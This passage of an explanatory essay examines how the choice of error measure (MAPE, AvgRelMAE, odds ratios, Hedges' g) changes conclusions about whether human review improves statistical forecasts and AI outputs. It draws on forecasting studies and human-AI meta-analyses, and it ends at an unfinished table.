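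The mean is far below the median partly because a minority of the experts' forecasts were very inaccurate, and partly because of the usual bias in arithmetic means of error ratios, which here favours the software. For forecasts ten months ahead, the median change in RMSPE was −2.8% and the mean was −304%. For the halfway forecast, whether MAPE got better or worse depends on whether the mean or the median is used.

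These experts also may not have been reviewing the software's forecasts. *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) cites a survey of 42 such experts, of whom only 20 said they used the software's forecast as an input. The other 22 made their own. Their results compare a person working alone with software working alone, so we learn little from them about what a person adds by checking the software's output.

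### One company, eight measures

Davydenko and Fildes applied many error measures to a single company's forecasts, which avoided the problem of comparing different companies. They used an extended dataset from one of the four companies in the 2009 study, the maker of household and personal care products. It contains 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products, from March 2004 to July 2007. Planners changed 4,779 of the forecasts, raising 3,394 and lowering 1,385. The typical increase was about 51%, compared with 25% for reductions.

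These are the results for the 4,779 changed forecasts:

| Measure | Software's forecast | Planner's forecast | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.88% | 56.85% | 19% larger |
| MAPE, 2% trimmed | 34.51% | 37.22% | 8% larger |
| MdAPE | 24.98% | 19.98% | 20% smaller |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 | 6% smaller |
| MAD/MEAN, averaged over products | 0.36 | 0.37 | 3% larger |
| MAD/MEAN, 5% trimmed | 0.33 | 0.31 | 6% smaller |
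| GMRAE | 1.00 | 0.86 | 14% smaller |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 | 10% smaller |

Using the same forecasts and sales, an analyst could have reported anything from a 20% improvement to a 19% deterioration, depending on which of these measures they picked.

Trimming accounts for some of the spread. The planners' MAPE is 9.0 percentage points worse than the software's, but only 2.7 points worse without the most extreme 2% of errors, so those errors account for about 70% of the gap. With MAD/MEAN, trimming reverses which forecasts look more accurate. Davydenko and Fildes conclude that MAD/MEAN is highly unstable on such data, and they don't draw firm conclusions from MASE either, because a few short series with small naive-forecast errors can dominate it.

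The MdAPE improved by a fifth, but it doesn't reflect the size of the larger errors.

### Raising forecasts and lowering them

The disagreement becomes easier to understand when the changes are split by direction:

| Measure | Raised: software → planner | Lowered: software → planner |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.85% → 61.54% | 70.45% → 45.13% |
| MAPE, 2% trimmed | 30.98% → 40.56% | 48.71% → 30.12% |
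| MdAPE | 25.48% → 20.65% | 23.90% → 17.27% |
| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 |
| MAD/MEAN, averaged over products | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.24 |
| GMRAE | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 0.70 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 |

Every measure shows a large improvement for forecasts that planners lowered. The results conflict only for forecasts that planners raised, where MAPE increased by more than half and AvgRelMAE fell by 4%.

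An invented example shows how this can happen. The software forecasts sales of 100 units, and the planner raises the forecast to 150 because they expect a promotion to do well. Customers buy 200 units if the promotion succeeds and 50 if it fails.

| Actual demand | Software's error | Planner's error | Change in units | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 (50%) | 50 (25%) | −50 | −25 |
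| 50 | 50 (100%) | 100 (200%) | +50 | +100 |

The planner's upward change adds as many units of error when it is wrong as it removes when it is right. But it adds four times as many percentage points as it removes, because it is wrong when demand turns out low, and low demand makes percentage errors large. If the planner is right three times out of four, the mean absolute error falls from 87.5 units to 62.5, but MAPE rises from 62.5% to 68.8%. The planner would have to be right four times out of five to keep MAPE from rising.

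The distortion helps the planner when they lower a forecast. Suppose they cut the forecast from 100 to 50. If demand is 25, the cut reduces the error by 50 units and the percentage error by 200 points. If demand is 200, the cut increases the error by 50 units but the percentage error by only 25 points. With these two outcomes, the planner could be right one time in eight and still improve the MAPE.

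The company's data show this pattern. Davydenko and Fildes calculated, for each product, the rank correlation between actual demand and how much the planner's change helped. The correlation averaged about 0.47 for upward changes and −0.44 for downward ones, so upward changes helped most when demand was high, and downward changes when it was low. The divisor also affected the scores of the software's own forecasts, with a MAPE of 70% on those that planners lowered and 39% on those they raised, although the MASE was almost the same for both groups.

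This bias doesn't always reverse the overall verdict. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) examined 3,012 forecasts for 254 products at another consumer goods company. Overall, the planners' changes improved accuracy on every measure used. But for upward changes alone, the trimmed MAPE rose slightly, from 25.98% to 26.11%, while the geometric mean of the MAE ratios was about 0.88, a 12% improvement. The benefit of raising forecasts didn't show up in percentage errors at this company either, but the benefit of lowering them was large enough to keep the overall result positive.

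### How much the 10% improvement means

Davydenko and Fildes favour the AvgRelMAE result, that planners reduced the error by 10% on average. A simple count of successes supports them, and it needs no divisor at all:

| Direction | Changes | Changes that reduced the error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 3,394 | 1,815 | 53.5% |
| Lowered | 1,385 | 915 | 66.1% |
| All | 4,779 | 2,730 | 57.1% |

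More than half of the planners' changes improved the forecast, whether they raised or lowered it, though the margin was small for increases. This success rate doesn't measure the size of the gains and losses, so it could be above 50% even if the changes did more harm than good.

These figures cover only the forecasts that planners changed. The company also paid for the time they spent reviewing another 2,103 forecasts that they left alone. Review improved about 40% of all 6,882 forecasts. Including the unchanged forecasts would also move each product's MAE ratio closer to 1, because they add the same error to both versions, so the average improvement across all the forecasts planners reviewed was probably smaller than 10%.

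The total loss can also rise when AvgRelMAE is below 1, as it did at the three-task firm. Davydenko and Fildes report no total in cases or euros, so the planners may have improved the forecasts for many minor products and worsened those for a few major ones.

The planners may also have been minimising a different loss. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites a survey in which 63.9% of forecasters considered forecasting too low more costly than forecasting too high. If an empty shelf costs more than a leftover box, raising a forecast can be worthwhile even when it makes the average error larger.

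Fahimnia and colleagues regard this as a misunderstanding of the task. A forecast should state expected demand, and the company should add its safety margin later, when it decides how much to stock. In earlier experiments by Fahimnia and others, forecasters added a margin even when they were told not to and were paid for accuracy. The 2024 experiment had 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants tended to forecast too high during promotions when the company had a strict target for avoiding shortages. If the company then adds its own margin, it pays for two safety margins. If it doesn't, the planner's margin may save it money, even if the planner has a poor AvgRelMAE.

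### Forecast value added

Companies commonly make this comparison themselves and call it forecast value added. Doherty (2023), in *Forecast Value Added*, describes the method's ultimate goal as eliminating waste by removing human overrides that don't increase accuracy. The choice of error measure can therefore determine whether planners are still allowed to change forecasts.

At the household goods company, a report based on MAPE would put the value added by the planners' adjustments at −9 percentage points, and under Gilliland's rule the company would tell them to stop. A report based on AvgRelMAE would show a 10% improvement from the same adjustments. That report would be even more useful if it separated upward from downward adjustments, because the upward ones, 71% of the total, reduced the error by only 4%. Whether the upward adjustments are worth making depends on the cost of the planners'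 time.

MAPE also gives planners a bad incentive. A planner whose bonus depends on it has little reason to raise a forecast, even when a sales promotion looks promising. Davydenko and Fildes accept that most organisations will insist on keeping MAPE or something similar. They advise forecasters to produce forecasts that score well on the organisation's measure, while using AvgRelMAE to check whether adjustments actually improve accuracy. This advice is realistic, but following it may mean knowingly issuing forecasts that are too low.

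Comparing individual planners is harder than evaluating the review step as a whole. *Phorecaster365* warns that managers may assign difficult cases to particular planners, so large errors on a planner's overrides don't show that the planner caused them. Suppose one planner handles established products, where the software is usually off by 5%, and a colleague handles new launches, where it is off by 60%. Measuring each planner's error relative to the software's is fairer to the colleague, but it also gives the colleague far more room to improve on the software. *Phorecaster365* recommends reporting results by reason for the change, difficulty and forecast horizon instead of just ranking reviewers. It also recommends recording review time, which is needed to calculate the marginal value of review.

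Doherty notes that the method presupposes that greater accuracy is worth pursuing. Some researchers have measured financial results instead. In a field experiment at a spare parts chain, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* found that letting merchants change the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

### Later studies, including forecasts from machine learning

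In 2025, Fildes and colleagues pooled 147,000 forecasts and measured forecast value added and bias. On average, adjustments improved forecast value added for just over half of products, but the share varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the analysis, give a range of 16.5% to 84.4%, apparently for the share of products that improved. Lowering a forecast typically helped, particularly when the reduction was large, and raising one was more likely to do harm, as in 2009.

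The analysis found only weak evidence that planners effectively used relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value. This casts some doubt on the usual justification for human review, that people know things the software doesn't.

Companies can cheaply improve the forecasts they get from the same planners. Fildes and colleagues made the adjusted forecasts more accurate with a procedure that corrects for the planners' typical bias, much as Franses and Legerstee did by taking the midpoint between the software's forecast and the planner's. Training may also help. In *Do Experts' SKU Forecasts Improve after Feedback?*, Legerstee and Franses (2014) followed experts for three months after they had received feedback and a course on the statistical program. The experts' forecasts moved closer to the software's and became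 substantially more accurate. The study compared the periods before and after the training, so easier market conditions could account for part of the improvement.

Newer studies look at people revising forecasts from machine learning. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) examined 30 million AI-generated forecasts from a large European grocery retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day. They measured accuracy and found that planners' interventions did not improve it on average, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by the university where two of them work. The planners' optimism was again part of the problem. Daily sales of one product in one shop are often close to zero, so the choice of error measure probably matters even more here than for a manufacturer's monthly forecasts.

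In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) compared full automation with two arrangements that gave people a larger role. Their field experiment, in retail, also used forecast accuracy as the outcome. They theorised that the accuracy of such forecasts depends critically on how uncertain the prediction is and how far ahead it looks. The horizon mattered in the pharmaceutical data, where the experts did the least damage when forecasting far ahead. Franses and Legerstee had suggested that this was because statistical forecasts for distant months drift towards the long-run average, so a person who has noticed a recent trend has more to add.

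Some research measures how planners adjust forecasts, not whether their adjustments improve accuracy. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching from a traditional forecasting system to an AI one. Managers consistently reduced forecasts that were too high and increased those that were too low, but an adjustment in the right direction still makes a forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as needed. If the software forecasts 100 and demand is 110, raising the forecast to 150 increases the error from 10 to 40.

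Review can also have more than one stage. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) describes experiments in which a planner accepts or revises an AI forecast and a supervisor then chooses between the two versions. If the planner's version would be used without the supervisor, the supervisor's contribution is that version's error minus the chosen version's error. Comparing the final forecast with the AI's would attribute the effect of the planner's revisions to the supervisor.

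The reviewer can also be software. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) gives the planner's job to an agent based on a language model, which makes limited changes to a first forecast and must support them with evidence. The same calculation applies to the agent's changes and to any changes a person makes when checking the agent's work.

### What carries over to other AI outputs

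The bias in percentage errors can affect any numerical output whose true value becomes known. For example, an AI system might estimate repair bills, and a reviewer might raise the estimates for cars that look badly damaged. When one of those bills turns out to be small, the reviewer's percentage error will be very large, even if raising the estimates saved money overall. Reporting upward and downward corrections separately would expose the problem, as it did for the planners. Choosing the measure before seeing the results is also safer, since a firm with eight measures can usually find one that favors the result it wants.

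The 10% improvement doesn't carry over to reviews of AI outputs. It came from one company's planners correcting forecasts from simple statistical software about twenty years ago. An AI system that already has data on promotions and holidays leaves a reviewer fewer obvious gaps to fill, though it may make other mistakes that a person would spot. Results also varied across the datasets that Fildes and colleagues pooled, which is a good reason not to assume any particular figure for a new setting.

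Forecasts are also unusually easy to score. Demand in March is roughly the same whether the company uses the original forecast or the adjusted one, so one outcome is enough to judge both. Many other decisions affect what happens next. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. When an AI system writes a summary or answers a legal question, there may be no numerical error to measure, so someone has to mark the output right or wrong, or grade it.

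## Measuring review on accuracy and quality scores

A batch's accuracy score is the share of its outputs marked correct, such as 90%, and its quality score is their average rating. Comparing gains across tasks can be difficult even though neither score is in units such as cases or euros. There are at least five common ways to state how much review raised a score, and which task gained more can depend on which one is used.

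### Five ways to state a gain

Suppose review raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on one task and from 50% to 55% on another. In these formulas, *a* is the AI-alone score and *r* is the reviewed score, both as shares between 0 and 1:

| Measure | Formula | 90% → 95% | 50% → 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | *r* − *a* | 5 | 5 |
| Score ratio | *r* ÷ *a* | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Share of errors removed | (*r* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*) | 50% | 10% |
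| Odds ratio | [*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)] ÷ [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] | 2.11 | 1.22 |
| Hedges' g | difference in means ÷ pooled standard deviation, with a small-sample correction | depends on the spread | depends on the spread |

The odds are the number of right answers per wrong one. They rise from 9 to 19 on the first task and from 1 to 1.22 on the second.

Both tasks gained the same number of percentage points. The second task gained more by the score ratio, but the first gained much more by the share of errors removed and the odds ratio. As with numerical errors, the results differ because the measures use different divisors. For the first task, the score ratio compares the 5 extra right answers with the 90 that the AI system already had, while the share of errors removed compares them with the 10 it was missing. The odds ratio uses both, since it equals the score ratio divided by the ratio of the error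 rates (1.056 ÷ 0.5 = 2.11). When an AI system is nearly always right, the score ratio is close to 1, so the odds ratio is roughly the factor by which review cut the errors.

Medical researchers have the same problem with recovery and death rates. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, explains in its handbook that a ratio of two shares cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline share. The limit is 1.5 for a baseline of 66%, but 1.11 for the first task's baseline of 90%, so a perfect reviewer on that task would barely beat the 1.10 that the other reviewer got by removing a tenth of the errors.

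The score ratio can also rank tasks differently if we count wrong answers instead of right ones. Score ratios of 1.06 and 1.10 become error ratios of 0.50 and 0.90, which reverses which task appears to gain more from review. The percentage-point gain only changes sign, and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal. Cochrane's rule of thumb is to count the less common outcome, which means counting errors for an AI system that is usually right. Cochrane also cites evidence that, for treatments meant to prevent harm, ratios based on the harms are more consistent than ratios based on their absence.

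On a single task, all five measures agree on whether review helped, but their averages over several tasks may disagree. Suppose accuracy on the first task still rises from 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the second falls from 50% to 44%. With 100 outputs per task, total errors rise from 60 to 61. Yet the geometric mean of the two odds ratios is 1.29, which suggests an improvement, and the geometric mean of the error ratios is 0.75, which suggests a 25% cut in errors.

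People also misread odds ratios as ratios of probabilities, a mistake that Cochrane describes as quite common in published reports. On the first task, the odds ratio is 2.11, but a reviewed output is 6% more likely to be right than an unreviewed one, not twice as likely.

The odds ratio is also undefined when every reviewed output is right, because the formula divides by zero. The usual correction adds one half to each of the four counts of right and wrong outputs before and after review. If the AI system gets 90 of 100 outputs right and the reviewer fixes the other 10, the corrected odds ratio is about 23. If the system gets 180 of 200 right and the reviewer fixes the other 20, the ratio doubles to about 46 only because the test is twice as long.

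### The ratio of means as a standard test

In *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems*, Campero, Vaccaro and colleagues (2022) proposed the score ratio, which they called the ratio of means, as a standard test for combinations of people and computers. For each experiment, they divided the average performance of people working with a computer by that of the person alone or the computer alone, whichever was better.

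They collected 79 results from 25 papers published in 2021. The supplement to a later version, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, gives a mean ratio of 0.96 and a median of 0.99. Only 38% of the ratios were above 1, and the highest was 1.36.

The ratio is appealing partly because people can guess it in advance. The team surveyed researchers in the field, most of whom had written papers in the collection, and got 49 replies. The median guesses were that half the results would beat both baselines, that the ratio would average 1.2, and that its maximum would be 2.0.

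Ratios make most sense for quantities where zero means that none of the thing measured is present. Two metres is twice as long as one metre, but 100°F is not twice as hot as 50°F in any useful sense. The team acknowledged in the supplement that percentages don't strictly qualify, since nobody can double a score of 60%, and a student who scores zero may still know something about the subject. They used ratios for percentages anyway, on the grounds that such ratios are often useful.

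Ratios also suit processes in which influences multiply. The team's own experiment measured how fast 100 programmers recreated web pages with and without GPT-3, an early large language model. If a page that is twice as hard halves everyone's speed, the ratio of speed with GPT-3 to speed without it stays the same. GPT-3 raised speed by a factor of 1.27 in a regression that accounted for the programmer, the page and the order of the tasks, and by 1.17 in a plain ratio of the averages. Accuracy can't behave this way near 100% because it can't rise above 100%.

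For scores with an upper limit, the team offered a transformation: divide the score by its distance from the limit. For a percentage, this gives the odds, so the ratio of two transformed scores is an odds ratio. The transformation always moves a ratio further from 1, and it moves ratios near the ceiling the most. Two experiments in the collection changed places as a result:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Score ratio to the better one | After transformation |
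|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopic images (sensitivity) | 93% | 89% | 96% | 1.03 | 1.75 |
| Conservation images (accuracy) | 58% | 50% | 62% | 1.06 | 1.16 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that someone finds. The better baseline here was the person alone, but the baseline that matters for review is the AI alone. Against the AI alone, score ratios and odds ratios also rank the two image sets in opposite orders. The score ratios are 1.08 for the endoscopic images and 1.24 for the conservation images, while the odds ratios are about 3.0 and 1.6.

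### When fewer is better

Four of the 79 results counted the steps players needed in a kitchen game, where fewer steps are better. In one, people alone needed 37.82 steps on average, the computer alone 34, and the two together 38.37. The combination was the worst of the three, but its ratio in the untransformed column is 1.01, which looks like a slight improvement.

For quantities like this, the team's transformation takes the reciprocal, so that a higher number means better performance. The ratio then falls to 0.89. Two things change along the way:

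1. The direction changes. Relative to the person alone, 38.37 ÷ 37.82 = 1.01 becomes 37.82 ÷ 38.37 = 0.99.
2. The better baseline changes. The untransformed calculation picks the larger number, 37.82, as the best performance. After inversion, the computer's 34 steps are correctly the best, and 34 ÷ 38.37 = 0.89.

Most of the drop comes from the second change. The same thing happened in another version of the game, where the ratio fell from 1.01 to 0.83.

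A study of review can avoid the second problem because its baseline is always the AI-alone output, whichever of the two is better. With that baseline, the combination needs 13% more steps than the AI alone, and inverting the ratio changes 1.13 to 0.89 without changing the conclusion. Subtraction is even simpler, because reversing the sign corrects the direction without changing the size of any difference. The same research group later did this for Hedges' g by multiplying time measurements by −1.

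### What Hedges' g divides by

Hedges' g is a difference between two means, expressed in standard deviations. For two groups with *N* participants in total:

g = ( mean₁ − mean₂ ) ÷ pooled standard deviation × ( 1 − 3 ÷ (4*N* − 9) )

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within the two groups. The last factor corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the result. It is 0.98 with 40 participants and 0.90 with 10.

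Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used g in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* to compare 370 results whose outcomes included accuracy, error and quality. Their preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, explains that the standard deviation measures how much participants' average scores across the test items differ. It therefore depends on who took part and how long the test was.

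Participants' averages differ partly because some people are better at the task and partly by luck. A longer test reduces the luck, so the standard deviation shrinks and g grows. The tests in the 2024 collection had anywhere from 15 to 500 images. Here is what that range does to an invented gain from 70% to 75% accuracy, if every participant gets a random selection of items:

| Standard deviation of participants' true ability | g with 15 items each | g with 500 items each |
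|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The gain is 5 points in every cell, but g ranges from fairly small to large by the conventional labels (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). A company that tests review on ten similar specialists with a long test will get a much bigger g than a company that uses a short test on a mixed group.

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge both issues. Their participants included doctors, crowdworkers and students, which makes the effect sizes less comparable, and their model did not account for differences in measurement error between short and long tests.

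Cochrane warns that standardising assumes that differences in standard deviations come from the scales, not the people. Where that is doubtful, it suggests taking the standard deviation from an outside source, such as a large group that took the same test. This would remove most of the variation in the table if every study used the same outside figure.

Comparing reviewed outputs with AI-alone outputs is also difficult because, if everyone reviews the same items, the AI-alone score is a single number with no spread between participants. Entering the AI system as a second group of equal size, with a standard deviation of zero, makes the pooled standard deviation 29% smaller than the reviewers' own, and g 41% larger. Glass's delta, a common alternative, can't be calculated here because it divides by the comparison group's standard deviation, which is zero.

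A single study rarely has reason to accept these complications. In *Effect size*, a guide for researchers who study how people use computers, Kay, Wacharamanotham and colleagues advise reporting differences in their original units whenever the units mean something. A difference of 100 milliseconds, for example, may matter a lot for feedback on a physical control but hardly at all for a chatbot's reply. They also advise against labelling effects small, medium or large. Cohen, who introduced these labels, based them on heights and IQ scores and recommended them only when no better frame of reference was available.

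### How peer review changed the measure

The ratio of means and the 370 values of g come from the same research project. The team submitted the paper about the ratio to Nature Human Behaviour, but the version published in October 2024 didn't contain the ratio. The journal's *Peer Review Information* shows how that happened.

The first referee called the ratio "straightforward and elegant". The second preferred the survey of published experiments and recommended "downplaying the idea of a ratio as a deep methodological contribution". A third objected that the ratio doesn't capture rare but serious errors.

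The authors did more than the second referee had asked. They removed the ratio, replied that they would use the "more common" Hedges' g, and dropped their GPT-3 experiments. They also expanded the collection from 25 papers to 74.

None of the referees had raised a statistical objection to ratios of percentages, although they could have. The published paper justifies g by saying that it has no units and corrects for small-sample bias, but the ratio has no units either. A better argument might have been that g handles outcomes where fewer is better without the problem seen in the kitchen game.

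Switching from ratios to g had two drawbacks. A ratio needs only two averages, but g also needs standard deviations, and the team left out experiments when it couldn't obtain them. A g of −0.23 is also harder to interpret than a score that is 4% lower.

The authors also changed their minds about averaging. In the supplement to the ratio paper, they declined to calculate a weighted average because the experiments covered so many tasks and technologies that it would be like estimating the average weight of all the animals on earth. The published paper reports one, using a model that allows the true effect to vary between experiments. That makes the calculation legitimate, but an average over such different tasks is still a poor prediction of the effect on any one of them.

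By either measure, the combinations did slightly worse on average than the better of the person and the AI. The collection also tripled in size when the measure changed, so we can't tell from the two versions how much the measure mattered.

### Ratings

Ratings are usually ordinal. A summary rated 4 is better than one rated 3, but the difference in quality between them may not equal the difference between summaries rated 3 and 2.

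Suppose an AI system writes ten summaries, and a rater gives each a 3, for "usable". After review, six get a 4, for "good", and four get a 2, for "misleading". The average rises from 3.0 to 3.2. But if a misleading summary is three steps worse than a usable one, its rating should count as 0, and the average falls to 2.4. The rater ranks the summaries in the same order in both cases.

Setting a pass mark avoids averaging the ratings, but the result then depends on the mark chosen. Review lowers the share of summaries that pass from 100% to 60% if the pass mark is 3, but raises it from 0% to 60% if the mark is 4. It is therefore best to set the mark before seeing the ratings, and to report how many outputs review moved up and how many it moved down.

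Averages of ratings are still common, and the supplement to the ratio paper defends them by quoting S. S. Stevens, the psychologist who devised the usual classification of scales. Stevens thought that means and standard deviations strictly "ought not to be used" on ordinal data, but that using them often led to useful results.

A ratio of ratings also depends on where the scale starts. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people edited AI-written summaries. The summaries' average quality was 4.7 out of 7 before editing and 5.5 after, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. Editing raised the score by a factor of 1.17. If the lowest possible rating was 1, renumbering the scale to run from 0 to 6 would raise that factor to 1.22. Cochrane gives the more extreme example of a scale from 20 to 30, where every ratio must lie between 0.67 and 1.5.

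The 0.8-point difference and the share of the gap to the top score that editing closed (0.8 out of 2.3, or 35%) are the same under either numbering. To judge whether 0.8 points is a lot, an organisation can ask the people who use the summaries what the smallest worthwhile improvement would be, and divide 0.8 by their answer. Medical researchers do this with symptom scales.

### Scores near the ceiling

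As AI systems improve, more of their scores are close to the maximum, and the score ratio becomes less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.3% of the Dutch word puzzles that all three people got right, so no reviewer could have raised that score by a factor of more than 1.05.

The share of errors removed and the odds ratio still register improvements when accuracy is close to 100%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% has a score ratio of only 1.01, but it removes 90% of the errors and has an odds ratio of about 10. Vaccaro and colleagues still suggest considering a nonlinear scale for accuracies in this range, citing the ratio paper.

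Whether such an improvement deserves a large number depends on the consequences of the errors. The supplement to the ratio paper gives aircraft accidents and server failures as cases where the last few errors are hard to prevent and well worth preventing. It contrasts them with cutting the cost of a customised report from $0.01 to $0.001, a tenfold improvement that may be worth nothing.

### Matching the measure to the question

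| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How many more outputs are right because of review? | Percentage points |
| What share of the AI system's errors does review remove, on balance? | Share of errors removed |
| By what factor does review change a quantity with a real zero, such as time or cost? | Ratio of means |
| How do effects compare between tasks with very different accuracy, in a statistical model? | Odds ratio |
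| What is the average effect over studies that share no common scale? | Hedges' g |

Percentage points are the natural starting point for deciding whether to pay for review, because they convert directly into a number of outputs. A gain of 5 points means one more right answer for every 20 outputs reviewed. If each check costs 2 euros, each additional right answer costs 40 euros. Medical researchers make the same calculation and call the 20 the "number needed to treat".

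Removing the same share of errors corrects fewer outputs when the AI system is rarely wrong, so the share alone doesn't measure how many outputs review corrects. But the share may predict the effect of review better than the percentage-point reduction does when the error rate changes, for instance because the organisation buys a newer model. If review cut the error rate from 20% to 10% in a pilot study, it can't cut another 10 percentage points from a model that is wrong 7% of the time, but it could again remove half of the errors, leaving 3.5%. Review may remove less than half, though, because the newer model's errors may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who sometimes changes right answers to wrong ones will have more chances to do so.

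## Choosing the comparison: human alone, AI alone or the better of the two

An effect size needs a baseline. Studies of people working with AI use the person alone, the AI alone, or whichever of the two did better, and the same result can be a gain against one baseline and a loss against another. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical datasets in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. These are the shares of correct diagnoses, calculated from their counts:

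| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Final diagnosis | Change from doctors alone (points) | Change from AI alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | +7.1 | −3.6 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | +9.4 | +10.4 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | +4.9 | −5.6 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | +2.6 | −0.5 |
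| Endoscopy, colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | +1.6 | +4.3 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | +3.4 | +7.3 |

The final diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors' own in all seven datasets, but more accurate than the AI's in only three. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors the AI system needs the comparison with doctors alone. If it already has the system and is deciding whether a doctor should check the system's answers, it needs the comparison with the AI alone.

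In five of the seven datasets, the AI system was a simulation, so the researchers set its accuracy. A more accurate simulated system would have made the doctors' contribution look smaller.

### Augmentation and synergy

Researchers call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the person with AI also does better than the AI alone. All seven clinical datasets show augmentation, and three of them show synergy.

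Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems usually have synergy in mind, because otherwise they would just use the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. This is a good argument when an organisation can freely choose between the person, the AI and the combination. Often it can't, because having people do all the work would be too slow or too expensive. The edited AI summaries scored higher than the unedited ones but lower than the summaries people wrote themselves, so the combination did not show synergy, although review clearly improved the AI's output. Whether to write the summaries from scratch instead depends on how much longer that takes.

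Passing the test doesn't show much either. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to using "better than both" as a stand-alone yes-or-no standard. A person who is right 40% of the time and an AI system that is right 45% of the time would pass it by reaching 46% together. The standard doesn't measure the size of the gain or the effort it took. Performance can also improve on the whole dataset while getting worse for some group of patients or customers.

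### The 2024 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. For theirs, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only those that reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, which the team converted to Hedges' g, the difference in standard deviations. Because every experiment had all three scores, each comparison uses the same 370 effects:

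| Baseline | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The paper's abstract gives the synergy result, that combinations did significantly worse than the better of human alone or AI alone. The supplement compares combinations with AI alone, and that estimate favors the combinations, although its confidence interval just includes zero. The synergy result therefore doesn't show that people make AI outputs worse.

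Even that positive average is misleading for many organisations, because it combines two very different groups of results:

| Who was better alone | Effects | g against human alone | g against AI alone | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human | 121 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |

When the AI alone outperforms the human alone, it is also the better of the two, so −0.53 and −0.54 estimate the same thing. So do 0.40 and 0.46 when the human is better. The figures differ slightly because they come from different statistical models. When the team analysed the 121 effects separately, both estimates were 0.39.

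The positive average effect relative to AI alone therefore comes from experiments in which the AI performed worse than the human. Few organisations would consider using such a system without review. Where the AI performed better, and dropping the review was a realistic option, adding a human lowered performance by about half a standard deviation.

An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, had both outcomes. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

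| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Adding human participants to the AI system lowered its accuracy by 4 percentage points on the hotel review task and raised it by 17 on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they don't test this.

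The type of task mattered too. Most of the effects came from decision tasks, in which participants chose between options or gave a number. Only 34 came from creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended such as a text:

| Type of task | Effects | g against AI alone | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 336 | 0.22 (−0.14 to 0.57) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
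| Creation | 34 | 1.07 (0.65 to 1.49) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |

The gain over AI alone on creation tasks is large, with a confidence interval well above zero. But these experiments date from mid-2023 or earlier, and today's models write much better, which probably leaves an editor less to improve. On tasks with a numerical answer, the closest to forecasting, humans working with AI did worse on average than AI alone (g = −0.77, 24 effects).

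### The 2026 update on generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost no overlap in studies. AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and update the results on a schedule. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers:

| Baseline | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
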